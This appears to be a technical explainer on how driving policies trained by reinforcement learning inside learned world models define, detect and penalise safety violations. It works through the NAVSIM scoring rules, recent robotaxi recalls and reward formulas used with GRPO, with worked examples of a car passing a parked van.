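# Safety constraints and safety rewards for driving policies trained inside learned world models

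## Training a driving policy inside a learned world model

A driving policy is the trained function that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path or a control command. Most developers train it by imitation, adjusting the policy until its paths match those recorded from expert drivers. *SimWAM* (2026) points out that imitation confines the policy to demonstrated behaviour. Matching the recorded paths is also only an indirect measure of overall driving quality. A small error can take the car into situations that no expert recording covers. The policy may also learn the wrong cause for an action. For example, it may learn to brake because the car was already slowing, when the real reason was a pedestrian stepping out.

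In reinforcement learning, a driving policy tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A half-trained policy crashes often, so it needs somewhere safe to practise. A world model can provide this. It is a learned model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop if the car takes a given action, so a policy can practise on its predictions and crash thousands of times without hurting anyone.

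### One driving decision

A car is doing 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and a delivery van is parked half across its lane 60 metres ahead. The *state* is the whole situation, including things the car cannot sense, such as whether the van's driver is about to open the door. The car has to work from observations, which in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) are a front-camera image and five numbers about the car's own motion, such as its speed and steering angle. The *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The *policy* maps the observations so far to an action.

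The *reward* is the score for each step. In their set-up, which runs in a driving simulator called MetaDrive, it is roughly:

reward = 1.0 × distance gained along the lane + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) − 1.0 × (distance from lane centre ÷ lane width) − 40 if the car crashes or leaves the road

The policy also receives a bonus for finishing the route. It loses 0.5 points at every step while passing the van half a lane off centre, and earns nothing for progress while stopped behind it. Hitting the van loses it 40 points, as much as it earns by driving 40 metres if distance is counted in metres. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these rewards, where each step counts slightly less than the one before (by a factor of 0.997 here). Nobody writes a rule about vans, so the policy learns to avoid them by hitting them during training, probably many times, and losing 40 points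 each time.

### Why developers practise on predictions

On a real road, those losses would be crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues start training with random actions, which is harmless in a simulator but would be too dangerous in traffic. Robotics has a milder form of the same problem. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a failed attempt may damage something or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its plan.

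Hand-built simulators let a policy crash without real-world harm. The most widely used one in this research is CARLA, which renders streets with a graphics engine and runs scripted traffic. CARLA is slow, taking more than 40 seconds each time it loads a route and its scenarios. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier attempt to train a camera-based policy directly in CARLA, without a world model, took about 50 million steps and 57 days. Simulators also differ from real roads. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes graphics engines for looking artificial, and simpler traffic simulators for lacking three-dimensional geometry and having other road users that do not respond to the car.

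Recordings of real driving have realistic images and traffic, but the recorded traffic does not react to the policy. If the policy brakes harder than the recorded driver did, the car behind continues at its recorded speed. Reinforcement learning also requires the outcomes of actions the driver did not take, which the recording does not contain.

A world model fills that gap if its predictions are good, and it reduces the number of simulator interactions needed for training. In the MetaDrive experiment, the policy trained with a world model reached a total reward of nearly 200 after 80,000 interactions, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method without a world model, was still below 150 after 300,000. The experiment used one map and PPO's default settings, so the size of the saving may differ on other maps or with tuned settings.

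### How an imagined rollout is made

An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states that the world model generates, with no real or simulated driving behind it. Li, Jia and colleagues, in *Think2Drive* (2024), describe the loop for a policy trained in CARLA:

1. The world model takes one recorded moment and encodes it as a latent state, a compact set of numbers that stands for the scene.
2. The policy proposes an action from that latent state.
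3. The world model predicts the next latent state, given the current one and the action.
4. Small networks attached to the model, known as heads, read off the reward for the step and whether the episode has ended.
5. The loop returns to step 2, starting from the predicted state.

In symbols, with x for the observation, s for the latent state, a for the action, r for the reward, c for the end-of-episode flag, π for the policy and F for the predictive part of the world model:

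s₀ = encode(x₀), aₜ = π(sₜ), (sₜ₊₁, rₜ, cₜ) = F(sₜ, aₜ)

No sensor data enters after the first step. Think2Drive has no head for cost, the separate number used to record violations, so a designer who wants one has to add it at step 4 and train it.

The latent state has a deterministic part, which carries the memory of what has happened so far, and a random part, which the model samples at every step. While the world model is learning, it samples the random part using the real observation. During a rollout there is no observation, so it samples from memory alone. Training therefore penalises differences between the two distributions. Because of the random part, the same start and the same action can lead to several futures. The van's door opens in some and stays shut in others, so whether an imagined rollout ends in a crash is a matter of probability.

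Prediction errors pile up with each step, so rollouts are short. Think2Drive stops after 15. A second network, the critic, then estimates all the reward still to come:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₄ + γ¹⁵ × critic(s₁₅)

Here γ is the discount for later steps. The actual training target blends several such sums of different lengths. At ten decisions a second, the rate Li, Jia and colleagues use in an example, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in that time. The van 60 metres ahead is therefore outside the rollout, and only the critic's estimate can reflect the danger it poses. The critic learned from other imagined rollouts, so its estimate carries over any errors in them.

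The end-of-episode flag also matters for safety, because Li, Cao and colleagues multiply the reward at every later step by the predicted probability that the drive is still going on. When the model predicts a crash, the policy therefore loses future reward as well as the 40 points. If the model fails to predict the crash, the imagined car passes through the van and keeps collecting points.

Both systems alternate this loop with driving in the simulator. The updated policy's new driving data joins the stored recordings, and the world model trains on it before the next round of rollouts.

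### Three kinds of world model

What a designer can measure in an imagined future depends on the form in which the model predicts it.

**Compact latent state.** The models above predict only a few hundred or thousand numbers per step, so they need little enough compute to run hundreds of rollouts in parallel. A person can't interpret these numbers directly, so a designer can measure only what a head has learned to extract from them. The heads usually predict reward and end of episode, but Li, Cao and colleagues train two more. One predicts the distance to the left and right lane boundaries and the car's angle to the lane, and the other predicts the relative position and speed of up to three nearby vehicles. They use these heads only to shape the latent state during training. The same outputs would let a designer define a near miss as a gap below some number of metres, provided the head is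 accurate on both predicted and observed states.

**Three-dimensional occupancy grid.** The model divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts what will fill each one: the car itself, another vehicle, road, pavement, vegetation or a building. Yan and colleagues give their model the past grids and a complete candidate path, and it predicts a series of future grids along that path. Violations can be measured directly from these grids without a learned judge, although the labels in the grids are themselves predictions. If the car's cubes overlap another vehicle's, there is a collision, and the size of the overlap gives a rough idea of its severity. Cubes of pavement under the car mean that it has left the road. The grid also shows whether the roof clears a low bridge, which a flat map cannot. The drawback is that Yan and colleagues' approach relies on recordings in which three-dimensional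 objects have been labelled.

**Generated video.** These models predict what the cameras will show. They can learn from plain driving footage, and a person can watch the result, but collisions are hard to measure from pictures, and training for realistic pictures does not guarantee correct distances. They are also slow. In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from a video model that needs 100 refinement steps and about two seconds per frame, so a four-second future at two frames a second takes 16 seconds for each candidate path. They retrained the model to produce a frame's internal features in a single step, which takes 0.03 seconds, and found no loss in the final driving score. Their policy trains on those features, and the pictures remain available for inspection. A separate network, trained on scores from a rule-based simulator, rates each imagined future on eight items,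 including collisions, leaving the drivable area and traffic lights. *DreamerAD* is in effect a hybrid of video and latent state. It claims to be the first latent world model for efficient reinforcement learning in driving, but this overlooks Think2Drive.

### Models trained on a simulator and models trained on recorded driving

The source of the training data matters at least as much as the form of the prediction. Think2Drive and Raw2Drive, both from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained their world models on data from the CARLA simulator. Both targeted CARLA's second leaderboard, which adds 39 difficult situations, such as construction work that forces the car into the oncoming lane.

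Think2Drive receives the true positions of vehicles and obstacles, the map and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator instead of using cameras. It chooses from 30 control commands, and *CaRL* (2025) adopts this detail in another group's re-implementation. The developers trained it to handle all 39 situations in three days on one graphics processor. On their own benchmark, its figure for collisions with vehicles was 1.2, against 8.4 for Roach, a well-known policy trained without a world model. For collisions with pedestrians, the figures were 0.16 and 0.85. Think2Drive therefore still had some collisions even with perfect knowledge of the present scene. When the developers used it together with an existing camera-based method, the overall driving score fell from 83.8 to 36.4.

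Raw2Drive tries to close that gap with two world models. One takes the simulator's true data as input, the other takes camera images, and training pushes the second to match the first. Yang, Jia and colleagues report that on 220 short test routes, Raw2Drive finished 50% without a traffic violation and within the time limit. The best imitation-trained policy in their comparison finished 35%, and Think2Drive, which uses the true data, finished 85%. On the long official routes, Raw2Drive completed less than 10% of the distance. Its developers blame the scoring, which accumulates penalties and stops the test when a collision blocks the road. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the result is still poor.

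In a side experiment in Raw2Drive, the driving score on ten test routes dropped from 83.5 to 46.6 when the camera-based world model also had to learn to predict the reward, and to 34.5 when it had to predict the end-of-episode flag as well. Raw2Drive attributes this to neighbouring video frames that can look almost the same but carry very different rewards. The frame before an impact and the frame of the impact are such a pair. Raw2Drive therefore takes its rewards from the world model that receives the simulator's true data, which runs alongside on the same actions. A designer working from real footage has no simulator to supply that data and has to get it from labels or a perception system.

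The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) called the reliance on simulation a significant limitation of this line of work. AD-R1 and DreamerAD, each with a carmaker's staff or interns among its authors (Li Auto and Changan), start from recorded real driving instead. This removes the artificial graphics, but a fixed archive of competent human driving contains hardly any crashes, and the policy's new mistakes are never added to it. In CARLA, by contrast, the policy keeps crashing as it trains, and those crashes go into the world model's data. Li, Jia and colleagues even draw about half of the training samples from the moments just before an episode ends.

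Testing has the same problem. Both projects report results on the NavSim benchmark that they call closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect what happens next. But the NavSim paper's title describes the benchmark as "non-reactive", because the surrounding traffic follows the recording whatever the car does.

### Penalties, limits and what the model can predict

A safety reward is a term that lowers the reward when a violation occurs or nearly occurs. The designer fixes the penalty for a crash, such as the 40 points above, and the policy can offset it with progress. A safety constraint records violations in a separate cost and requires the policy to keep the expected cost under a set limit while it maximises reward.

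The central difficulty is that both the penalty and the constraint teach the policy to avoid only the violations that the world model predicts. Suppose that squeezing past the van gains 5 points over waiting, that a collision is penalised by 40 points, and that squeezing past really ends in a collision half the time. The expected gain is 5 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so the policy should wait. If the world model predicts a collision in only one case out of twenty, the expected gain becomes 5 − 0.05 × 40 = +3, and training pushes the policy to squeeze past. A penalty ten times larger would fix this case but make the policy too cautious wherever the model already predicted collisions accurately. If the model never predicts the collision, no penalty is large enough to help, and a constraint fails too because the limit appears to be satisfied. World models trained only on safe driving tend towards predicting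 no collisions, which Yan and colleagues call optimistic bias.

This dependence determines the order of work. A designer first decides which events count as violations and how to recognise them in a predicted scene, then writes them into training as a penalty or a limit. Next, the world model needs examples of crashes to learn from, and someone has to compare the violations it predicts with real ones before relying on a policy trained on them. Some error will remain after that comparison, so the training procedure and the car on the road both need ways of coping with it. The remaining question is what evidence would justify letting the policy drive among other people.

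## Deciding what counts as a violation

People can recognise a collision on a real road without defining it, but a collision in an imagined rollout has to be inferred from the world model's output, which may be numbers, labelled cubes or video frames. The designer therefore has to define each event on the list and choose a rule or network to detect it in the prediction.

### Five common violations

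The five events below appear on most lists of violations. Most of the thresholds come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, because developers now use its scoring rules for training as well as testing.

| Violation | When it counts | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car's outline overlaps that of a vehicle, a person or an object | Any overlap |
| Leaving the drivable area | Part of the car's outline lies outside the road surface marked on the map | Any part, at any moment |
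| Short time to collision | The car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and heading | About 1 second |
| Running a red light | The car enters the junction while its signal is red | Any entry |
| Driving against traffic | The car travels along a lane meant for the opposite direction | NAVSIM's code halves the score above 2 metres in one second and sets it to zero above 6 metres |

Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car approaching the parked van at 50 km/h has 4.3 seconds left at a distance of 60 metres, and drops below one second at 14 metres. *NAVSIM* (2024) repeats the calculation at every step of a four-second simulation, and a single step below the threshold sets the term to zero for the whole path. The measure can miss tailgating. A car driving 3 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to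 collision because the gap is not closing, although it would hit the car in front as soon as that car braked.

Red-light violations are hard to check because the rule requires knowing where the stop line is, which signal applies to the car's lane and what colour that signal is at each moment. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that NAVSIM's maps record a signal's state but not its exact position, so three-dimensional positions had to be constructed for that study. The original NAVSIM score left out traffic lights and stop signs.

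Driving against traffic is the violation that depends most on the situation. A car passing a stopped delivery van has to cross the centre line for a few metres. A strict rule would teach the policy to wait behind the van, possibly until the driver finishes the deliveries. This is a good reason to use the scores of 0, ½ and 1 that *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists for driving against traffic.

### Where the label comes from

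Geometry is the most common source of violation labels. A recorded drive with a map and labelled boxes around other road users shows where they were over the next few seconds. A program moves the car along a candidate path through that recording and checks for overlaps. Anyone can reproduce the result and trace a collision back to two boxes. But the check depends on complete and accurate data, and *NAVSIM* reports missing object classes, noisy positions and maps without road elevation. Recorded traffic also does not react to the car, so the program may find a crash that another driver would have prevented by slowing down.

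These labels describe the recorded future, while the policy trains on the imagined one. Yan and colleagues apply their overlap test to the imagined future. The occupancy grid can also reveal a path that passes too close to something. It can't reveal red-light violations or wrong-way driving, because a cube labelled "road" doesn't include signal colour or legal direction. It also can't represent a gap narrower than one cube. The worst errors come from the prediction. Yan and colleagues describe pedestrians who vanish when a path leads towards them, and lawns that turn into asphalt when the car drives onto them. In both cases the overlap test works correctly on a false scene and finds no violation. The model may also move the car off the path it was given, and then the test checks a path that the policy never proposed.

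A learned head takes less compute to run and can cover more kinds of event. For DreamerAD, Yang and colleagues used NAVSIM's rules to score 256 candidate paths per scene at every half-second up to four seconds. The head learned to predict these scores from the latent state, the path and the preceding frames, so it reproduces the rules' mistakes and adds its own. All the training paths ended within 10 metres lengthways, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees of heading of the human driver's end point. They set these limits because world models tend to hallucinate on paths far from the human one. The head therefore had no training labels for wild swerves and extrapolates when it scores them.

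The head might also learn a shortcut. Since it receives both the path and the imagined scene, it could learn that paths of a certain shape usually end in a crash, regardless of what is in the way. A designer can test for this by keeping the path fixed and removing the obstacle from the scene. If the predicted collision score hardly changes, the head is not using the scene.

A vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, can judge situations that no rule covers. It may well recognise the danger of a stopped school bus with its stop sign out, for example. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a vision-language model rate each recorded moment from 0 to 1, using the front camera image and the car's speed, and train the world model to predict the rating. But one image does not show how fast the other vehicles are moving or what is behind the car. A rating of 0.4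 is also hard to check against real driving, because it is not an event that anyone can count.

Geometric checks on well-labelled recordings are the best available reference for collisions and road edges, and designers who use another source should compare its results with those checks. Detecting red-light violations and wrong-way driving depends on what the map contains.

### The NAVSIM benchmark and its score

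NAVSIM takes its scenes from OpenScene, a compact version of the nuPlan dataset with 120 hours of driving. The policy receives images from eight cameras, laser distance measurements, the car's own motion and an instruction to go left, straight on or right.

Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. On the unfiltered data, a simple policy that held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human drivers. *NAVSIM* removed the scenes in which this policy scored above 80. It also removed those in which the human scored below 80, partly to get rid of faulty labels. That left about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing, on which the simple policy scores 22 and the human drivers 95.

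As a side effect, this filter removed every scene in which the human driver had a near miss by NAVSIM's own definition, because a path with a short time to collision can score at most 58. The human drivers therefore score 100 for time to collision on the test scenes. The missing near misses matter for anyone who trains a world model on the data.

In the test, the policy sees the scene once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), this produces 41 states, one every tenth of a second. The scorer then calculates the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same function to choose its own path. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it out as follows, with every term between 0 and 1:

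PDM score = collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The collision term is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car gains along the route, divided by the distance the rule-based planner could cover without crashing or leaving the road. Comfort checks that acceleration and its rate of change stay within limits. Because the collision and drivable-area terms multiply everything else, a zero in either makes the score for the whole scene zero.

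The extended score, introduced with the benchmark's second version, has two more multiplying terms and two more averaged ones:

extended score = collision × drivable area × driving direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) ÷ 16

The lane-keeping score is 0 if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at junctions. Consistency, officially called "extended comfort", compares the accelerations in successive plans.

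The second version also includes a filter based on the human driver. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that a term counts as 1 whenever the recorded driver broke the same rule. This avoids penalizing the policy for a sensible exception or a faulty label, but it also removes the penalty when the human made a real mistake. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists results from before and after a correction to this filter in the official code separately. Two published extended scores are therefore comparable only if both were computed with the same version of the filter.

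In its full form, the second version tests each policy twice. After the first path, the policy plans again from prepared synthetic views, with the car slightly shifted or turned. The scorer gives more weight to the views closest to where the first path ended, and multiplies their weighted average by the first score. Suppose the first path scores 0.9, a nearby view with a weight of 0.7 scores 1, and another with a weight of 0.3 scores 0 because the car crashes. The total is 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.63. The second test lowers the score of a policy that plans well from the human driver's position but cannot recover from its own small errors.

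### One crash, no points

In the van example, the car is now just behind the van, and the rule-based planner could cover 20 metres in the next four seconds. The policy has three candidate paths.

- **Wait.** The car creeps forward 4 metres, so progress is 0.2. All the other terms are 1. The score is (5 × 0.2 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.67.
- **Squeeze past.** The car covers the full 20 metres smoothly but clips the corner of the van. Progress and comfort are 1. Time to collision is 0, because it falls below one second just before the impact. The average is (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.58, and the collision term multiplies it by 0. The score is 0.
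- **Pass with room.** The car swings further out and covers 17 metres. The score is (5 × 0.85 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.94.

Without the multiplication, the crash would have scored almost as well as waiting. If the car had clipped a traffic cone instead of the van, it would have kept half its points, for a score of 0.29.

The extended score changes the order of the two safe paths. Passing with room takes the car across the centre line at about 15 km/h, or 4 metres in a second, so its driving direction score is ½. With lane keeping and consistency at 1, passing scores ½ × 15.25 ÷ 16 = 0.48 overall, while waiting scores 0.75. But if the recorded driver also crossed the line, the human filter raises the driving direction score to 1 and passing scores 0.95, so the policy's best choice depends on what that one driver did.

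Multiplication protects against this kind of trade only within a scene. The benchmark then averages over all scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting those averages back into the formula. More progress in some scenes can therefore make up for crashes in others. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a policy with a PDM score of 94.6, close to the human drivers' 94.8. The policy scores higher than the humans on progress, 91.6 against 87.5, but its collision term is 99.1 against their 100, which means it had at-fault collisions in at least a hundred of the 12,000 test scenes. A policy that crashes in one four-second scene out of a hundred is far less safe than a human driver, so a designer should always check the collision term separately.

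The PDM score is still better than the earlier score based on distance from the human path. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners on 396 scenes and found that the PDM score agreed more closely with the results of a 15-second simulation in which the planner could respond to events. However, it warns that a high PDM score does not guarantee good results in such a simulation, and recommends testing in CARLA as well.

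### Severity, fault and near misses

In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists one injury.

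At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph. A yes-or-no collision label treats both impacts the same, so it gives a policy that can no longer avoid hitting a child no reason to brake. A severity label does, whether it uses impact speed or, as Yan and colleagues do, the volume of the overlap. But light bumps are then penalized only slightly, and a policy may accept a few of them in return for progress. NAVSIM's half penalty for static objects is a poor substitute for severity because it ignores speed. A policy that hits a concrete barrier at 50 km/h keeps half its points, while one that touches a parked car at walking pace loses them all. One reasonable solution is to count every collision towards the safety limit and use severity only to shape the reward.

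Designers also have to decide whether to count collisions that are not the policy's fault. *NAVSIM* ignores some of these, for example when the policy's car is standing still or when another car runs into it from behind. This makes sense with recorded traffic, because the car behind cannot brake in response to the policy. But it also removes a reason for the policy to look backwards. In *NAVSIM*'s comparison, a policy with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while two larger systems with cameras on all sides scored 83.4 and 84.0. The developers suspect that the fault rule partly explains why the scores are so close. The argument for ignoring rear-end collisions is much weaker in a world model where other cars react, because a policy can cause them by braking sharply for no reason, even if the law usually blames the driver behind.

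Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they give the policy more frequent feedback, but they are harder to define. A time-to-collision threshold of one second catches only the last moment before an impact, while a threshold of three or four seconds would flag a good deal of ordinary city driving and make the policy overly cautious. A short time to collision can remove at most 5/12 (42%) of the original PDM score, but only 5/16 (31%) of the extended score, because the new terms reduce its share of the total weight. The extended score is stricter about traffic rules but more lenient about near misses, probably unintentionally.

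### Violations nobody listed

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show what can happen in situations that such a list doesn't cover. On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo changed its maps and stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

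None of the five rules above covers this event. The map still marks a flooded lane as drivable, the water has no bounding box for the car to collide with, and there is no signal to obey. Slowing down also looks cautious. An imagined rollout that ended in the water could therefore have received the maximum safety score.

The recall over closed construction zones involved 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past motorway ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The report says the software in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. Waymo updated the software in June. Neither report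 gives grounds for blaming a learned world model.

Ranking rules wrongly is a different problem from leaving one out. The software may have had a rule against entering construction zones and still entered one because another rule outweighed it. The same thing had happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes an update to stop the software from giving priority to staying out of other vehicles' way. The designer therefore has to rank the violations as well as list them, and test cases in which two of them conflict. Even then, a fix may not work. NHTSA is investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses again, and most of those violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

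The construction-zone problem also came back. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*) reports 11 cases between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymo taxis entered closed motorway lanes. None involved a collision, but three happened after Waymo introduced new restrictions on 6 November. California then banned the cars from its motorways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

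Waymo filed another recall in November over a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car correctly stopped when the officer signaled. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle, Tiền Phong reports. A rating based on a single image would miss this violation because the signal to stop came earlier. Detecting it in an imagined rollout requires a label that accounts for the earlier signal and a world model that continues to represent the officer while hidden from view.

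## Encoding safety as a reward

Developers turn a list of violations into a safety reward by adding penalties to the other terms, multiplying the whole score by a safety gate, or adding up logarithms. The choice affects how much collision risk the policy will accept in return for progress, which is often far more than you would expect from the formula.

### Added penalties

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldRFT*, use the plainest penalty possible. Each point on a path scores −1 if the car's outline overlaps another road user's, and 0 otherwise. (Pengxuan Yang is the first author of both WorldRFT and DreamerAD.)

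For AD-R1, Yan and colleagues also charge for severity. In every predicted frame they compare the cubes that the car occupies with those of each other road user:

overlap = cubes that both occupy ÷ cubes that either occupies

collision penalty = −(fixed charge for any contact + severity charge × overlap), added up over all frames and road users

Because of the fixed penalty, even light contact lowers the reward substantially. The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 20 for collisions, 15 for headroom, 10 for leaving the road, 2 for uneven ground, 1 for progress and 0.5 for keeping to the target speed.

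The published table gives the penalties negative weights, but the formulas already contain a minus sign. If both are applied as written, the signs cancel and a crash increases the reward. This is presumably a notation error, but anyone re-implementing the reward should check the signs.

More seriously, the overlap measure makes the severity penalty smaller for running over a person than for damaging a van. The cubes are 40 cm wide, so a car fills about 240 of them and a pedestrian perhaps 8. Even if the pedestrian is entirely inside the car's outline, the overlap is only 8 ÷ 240, or about 3%, while driving 80 cm into the back of a large van gives about 6%. Dividing by the smaller of the two volumes would fix this, because the pedestrian's overlap would then be 100%.

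The frames are also half a second apart. At 50 km/h a car moves 7 metres in that time, but it is less than 5 metres long. A pedestrian standing in the 2-metre gap between two successive positions would not overlap with the car in either frame. The check should therefore fill in the car's positions between frames.

Yan and colleagues measured the collision rate with different parts of the reward removed. The rate was 1.6% with the full reward and 1.8% without the safety penalties, which was also the rate before reinforcement learning. It rose to 2.0% without the progress and speed terms, so removing the incentive to move forward did not make the policy safer. These differences are small. If the test used all 12,000 NAVSIM scenes, 0.2 percentage points is about 24 scenes.

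### A gate that multiplies

In a weighted sum, enough progress can pay for a crash. The PDM score prevents this with a safety gate, and some developers use it directly as a training reward:

reward = safety gate × driving quality

*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) trains a traffic model with a similar product. It multiplies a collision term by a term for how closely the simulated movements match real ones, so that road users cannot avoid collisions by behaving unnaturally.

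A gate rules out a path that is certain to crash but does little to discourage one that might, because a crash can lose at most the score for that one scene. In the van example, passing with room scored 0.94 and waiting scored 0.67. Suppose that, because of an oncoming car, passing ends in a collision with probability p. The expected score for passing is then 0.94 × (1 − p), which is above 0.67 as long as p is below about 29%. A policy trained on this score should therefore pass the van even if the chance of a collision is one in four.

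### DreamerAD's logarithms

DreamerAD's reward model rates an imagined future on eight items. Yang and colleagues treat four of them as safety: collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The other four are progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. A near miss therefore counts as a matter of driving quality. The reward for one time step is:

reward = sum of wᵢ × log(sigmoid(rᵢ)) over the safety items + log(sum of wⱼ × rⱼ over the other items)

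Here r is an item's rating and w is its weight. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Large negative numbers come out close to 0, zero becomes 0.5, and large positive numbers come out close to 1.

Yang and colleagues argue that a collision drives its safety term towards zero and the logarithm towards minus infinity, so safety dominates the reward. Whether this is true depends on what rᵢ stands for.

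If the sigmoid's input is a score between 0 and 1, like the NAVSIM labels, the claim is wrong. A certain crash scores 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5 and the logarithm into −0.69. A perfectly safe path scores 1, which becomes 0.73 and then −0.31. With a weight of 1, the penalty for crashing is only 0.38 points, so a crashing path would still score higher than the safe path if its driving quality were more than about 46% higher.

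rᵢ is more likely to be the network's raw output, which can be any number. The training loss takes raw outputs, and the sigmoid then gives the predicted probability that the path is safe. The reward would then fall without limit as the network becomes more certain of a crash, but it would be finite for any actual output. An output of −5 means a predicted 99.3% chance of a crash and lowers the reward by 5 points. The other four items would also need a sigmoid, because the logarithm of a negative sum is undefined, but the printed formula doesn't apply one to them.

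Assuming that probabilities are meant throughout and that the safety weights are 1, adding the logarithms ranks single-step outcomes exactly as multiplying would. It only changes the distances between them:

| Predicted chance of a collision | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 99% | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 |

Doubling the driving quality adds 0.69 to the reward, which exactly offsets a 50% chance of a collision. At low risks, a 1% chance of a crash lowers the reward about as much as a 1% loss of driving quality. The logarithm therefore penalizes crashes heavily when the network is sure of them and lightly when they are rare, and the designer has to raise the safety weights to change this.

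The reward needs to stay finite, as it does here. If one candidate scored minus infinity, the group's average would be minus infinity too, and the training method described below could not compare the candidates.

DreamerAD calculates this reward over eight horizons, from half a second to four seconds, and takes a weighted sum of the results. A crash after one second lowers seven of the eight results, while a crash after 3.5 seconds lowers only two. This gives the policy a rough signal of where a path goes wrong and, with equal weights, penalizes early crashes more than late ones.

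### How GRPO turns scores into training

AD-R1, DreamerAD and WorldRFT all train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. In AD-R1 and DreamerAD one update works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of candidate paths for the same scene. AD-R1 uses 64 or 8, depending on the policy, because each one needs its own rollout.
2. The world model imagines what happens along each path.
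3. The reward function scores each imagined future.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
5. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around the average. This gives the path's advantage.
6. It makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, for a group of G paths with rewards r₁ to r_G:

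Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average) ÷ standard deviation

loss = −(1/G) × sum of Aᵢ × log π(pathᵢ)

Suppose the group for the van scene has four candidate paths. One passes the van with room and scores 0.94, two wait and score 0.67 each, and one clips the van and scores 0. The average is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the advantages are +1.07 for passing, +0.29 for each waiting path and −1.64 for the crash. Training shifts the policy away from the crash and mostly towards passing.

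Developers add terms that limit each policy update. DreamerAD and WorldRFT restrict how much the probability of a path can change in one update and penalise differences from the original policy. DreamerAD and AD-R1 also keep an imitation term. This preserves the policy's human-like driving but makes it harder for the policy to improve in scenes where the original behaviour was dangerous.

GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of a critic. This avoids training a separate network, but it leaves nothing to estimate what happens after the path ends. If a three-second path leaves the car on course to hit a wall at second four, the reward doesn't reflect the danger unless a term such as time to collision detects it.

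### When every candidate crashes

Because GRPO compares candidates only with each other, it can reinforce a crash. Suppose all four candidates hit the van, and a reward with a severity penalty gives them −21, −24, −27 and −28. The average is −25 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the mildest crash has an advantage of +1.46. It is therefore reinforced more strongly than the good path was in the previous group.

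Reinforcing the lightest crash among the candidates is useful when a collision is unavoidable. It is a problem when a safe path exists and the policy did not sample it, because the update then makes a crash more likely. *OWMDrive* (2026) prevents this by giving every candidate that collides or leaves the road the same fixed negative advantage. For the remaining candidates, it replaces negative advantages with zero, so a safe path never becomes less likely merely because another was faster. However, this treats all crashes the same. If every candidate crashes, training makes them all less likely without indicating which is better.

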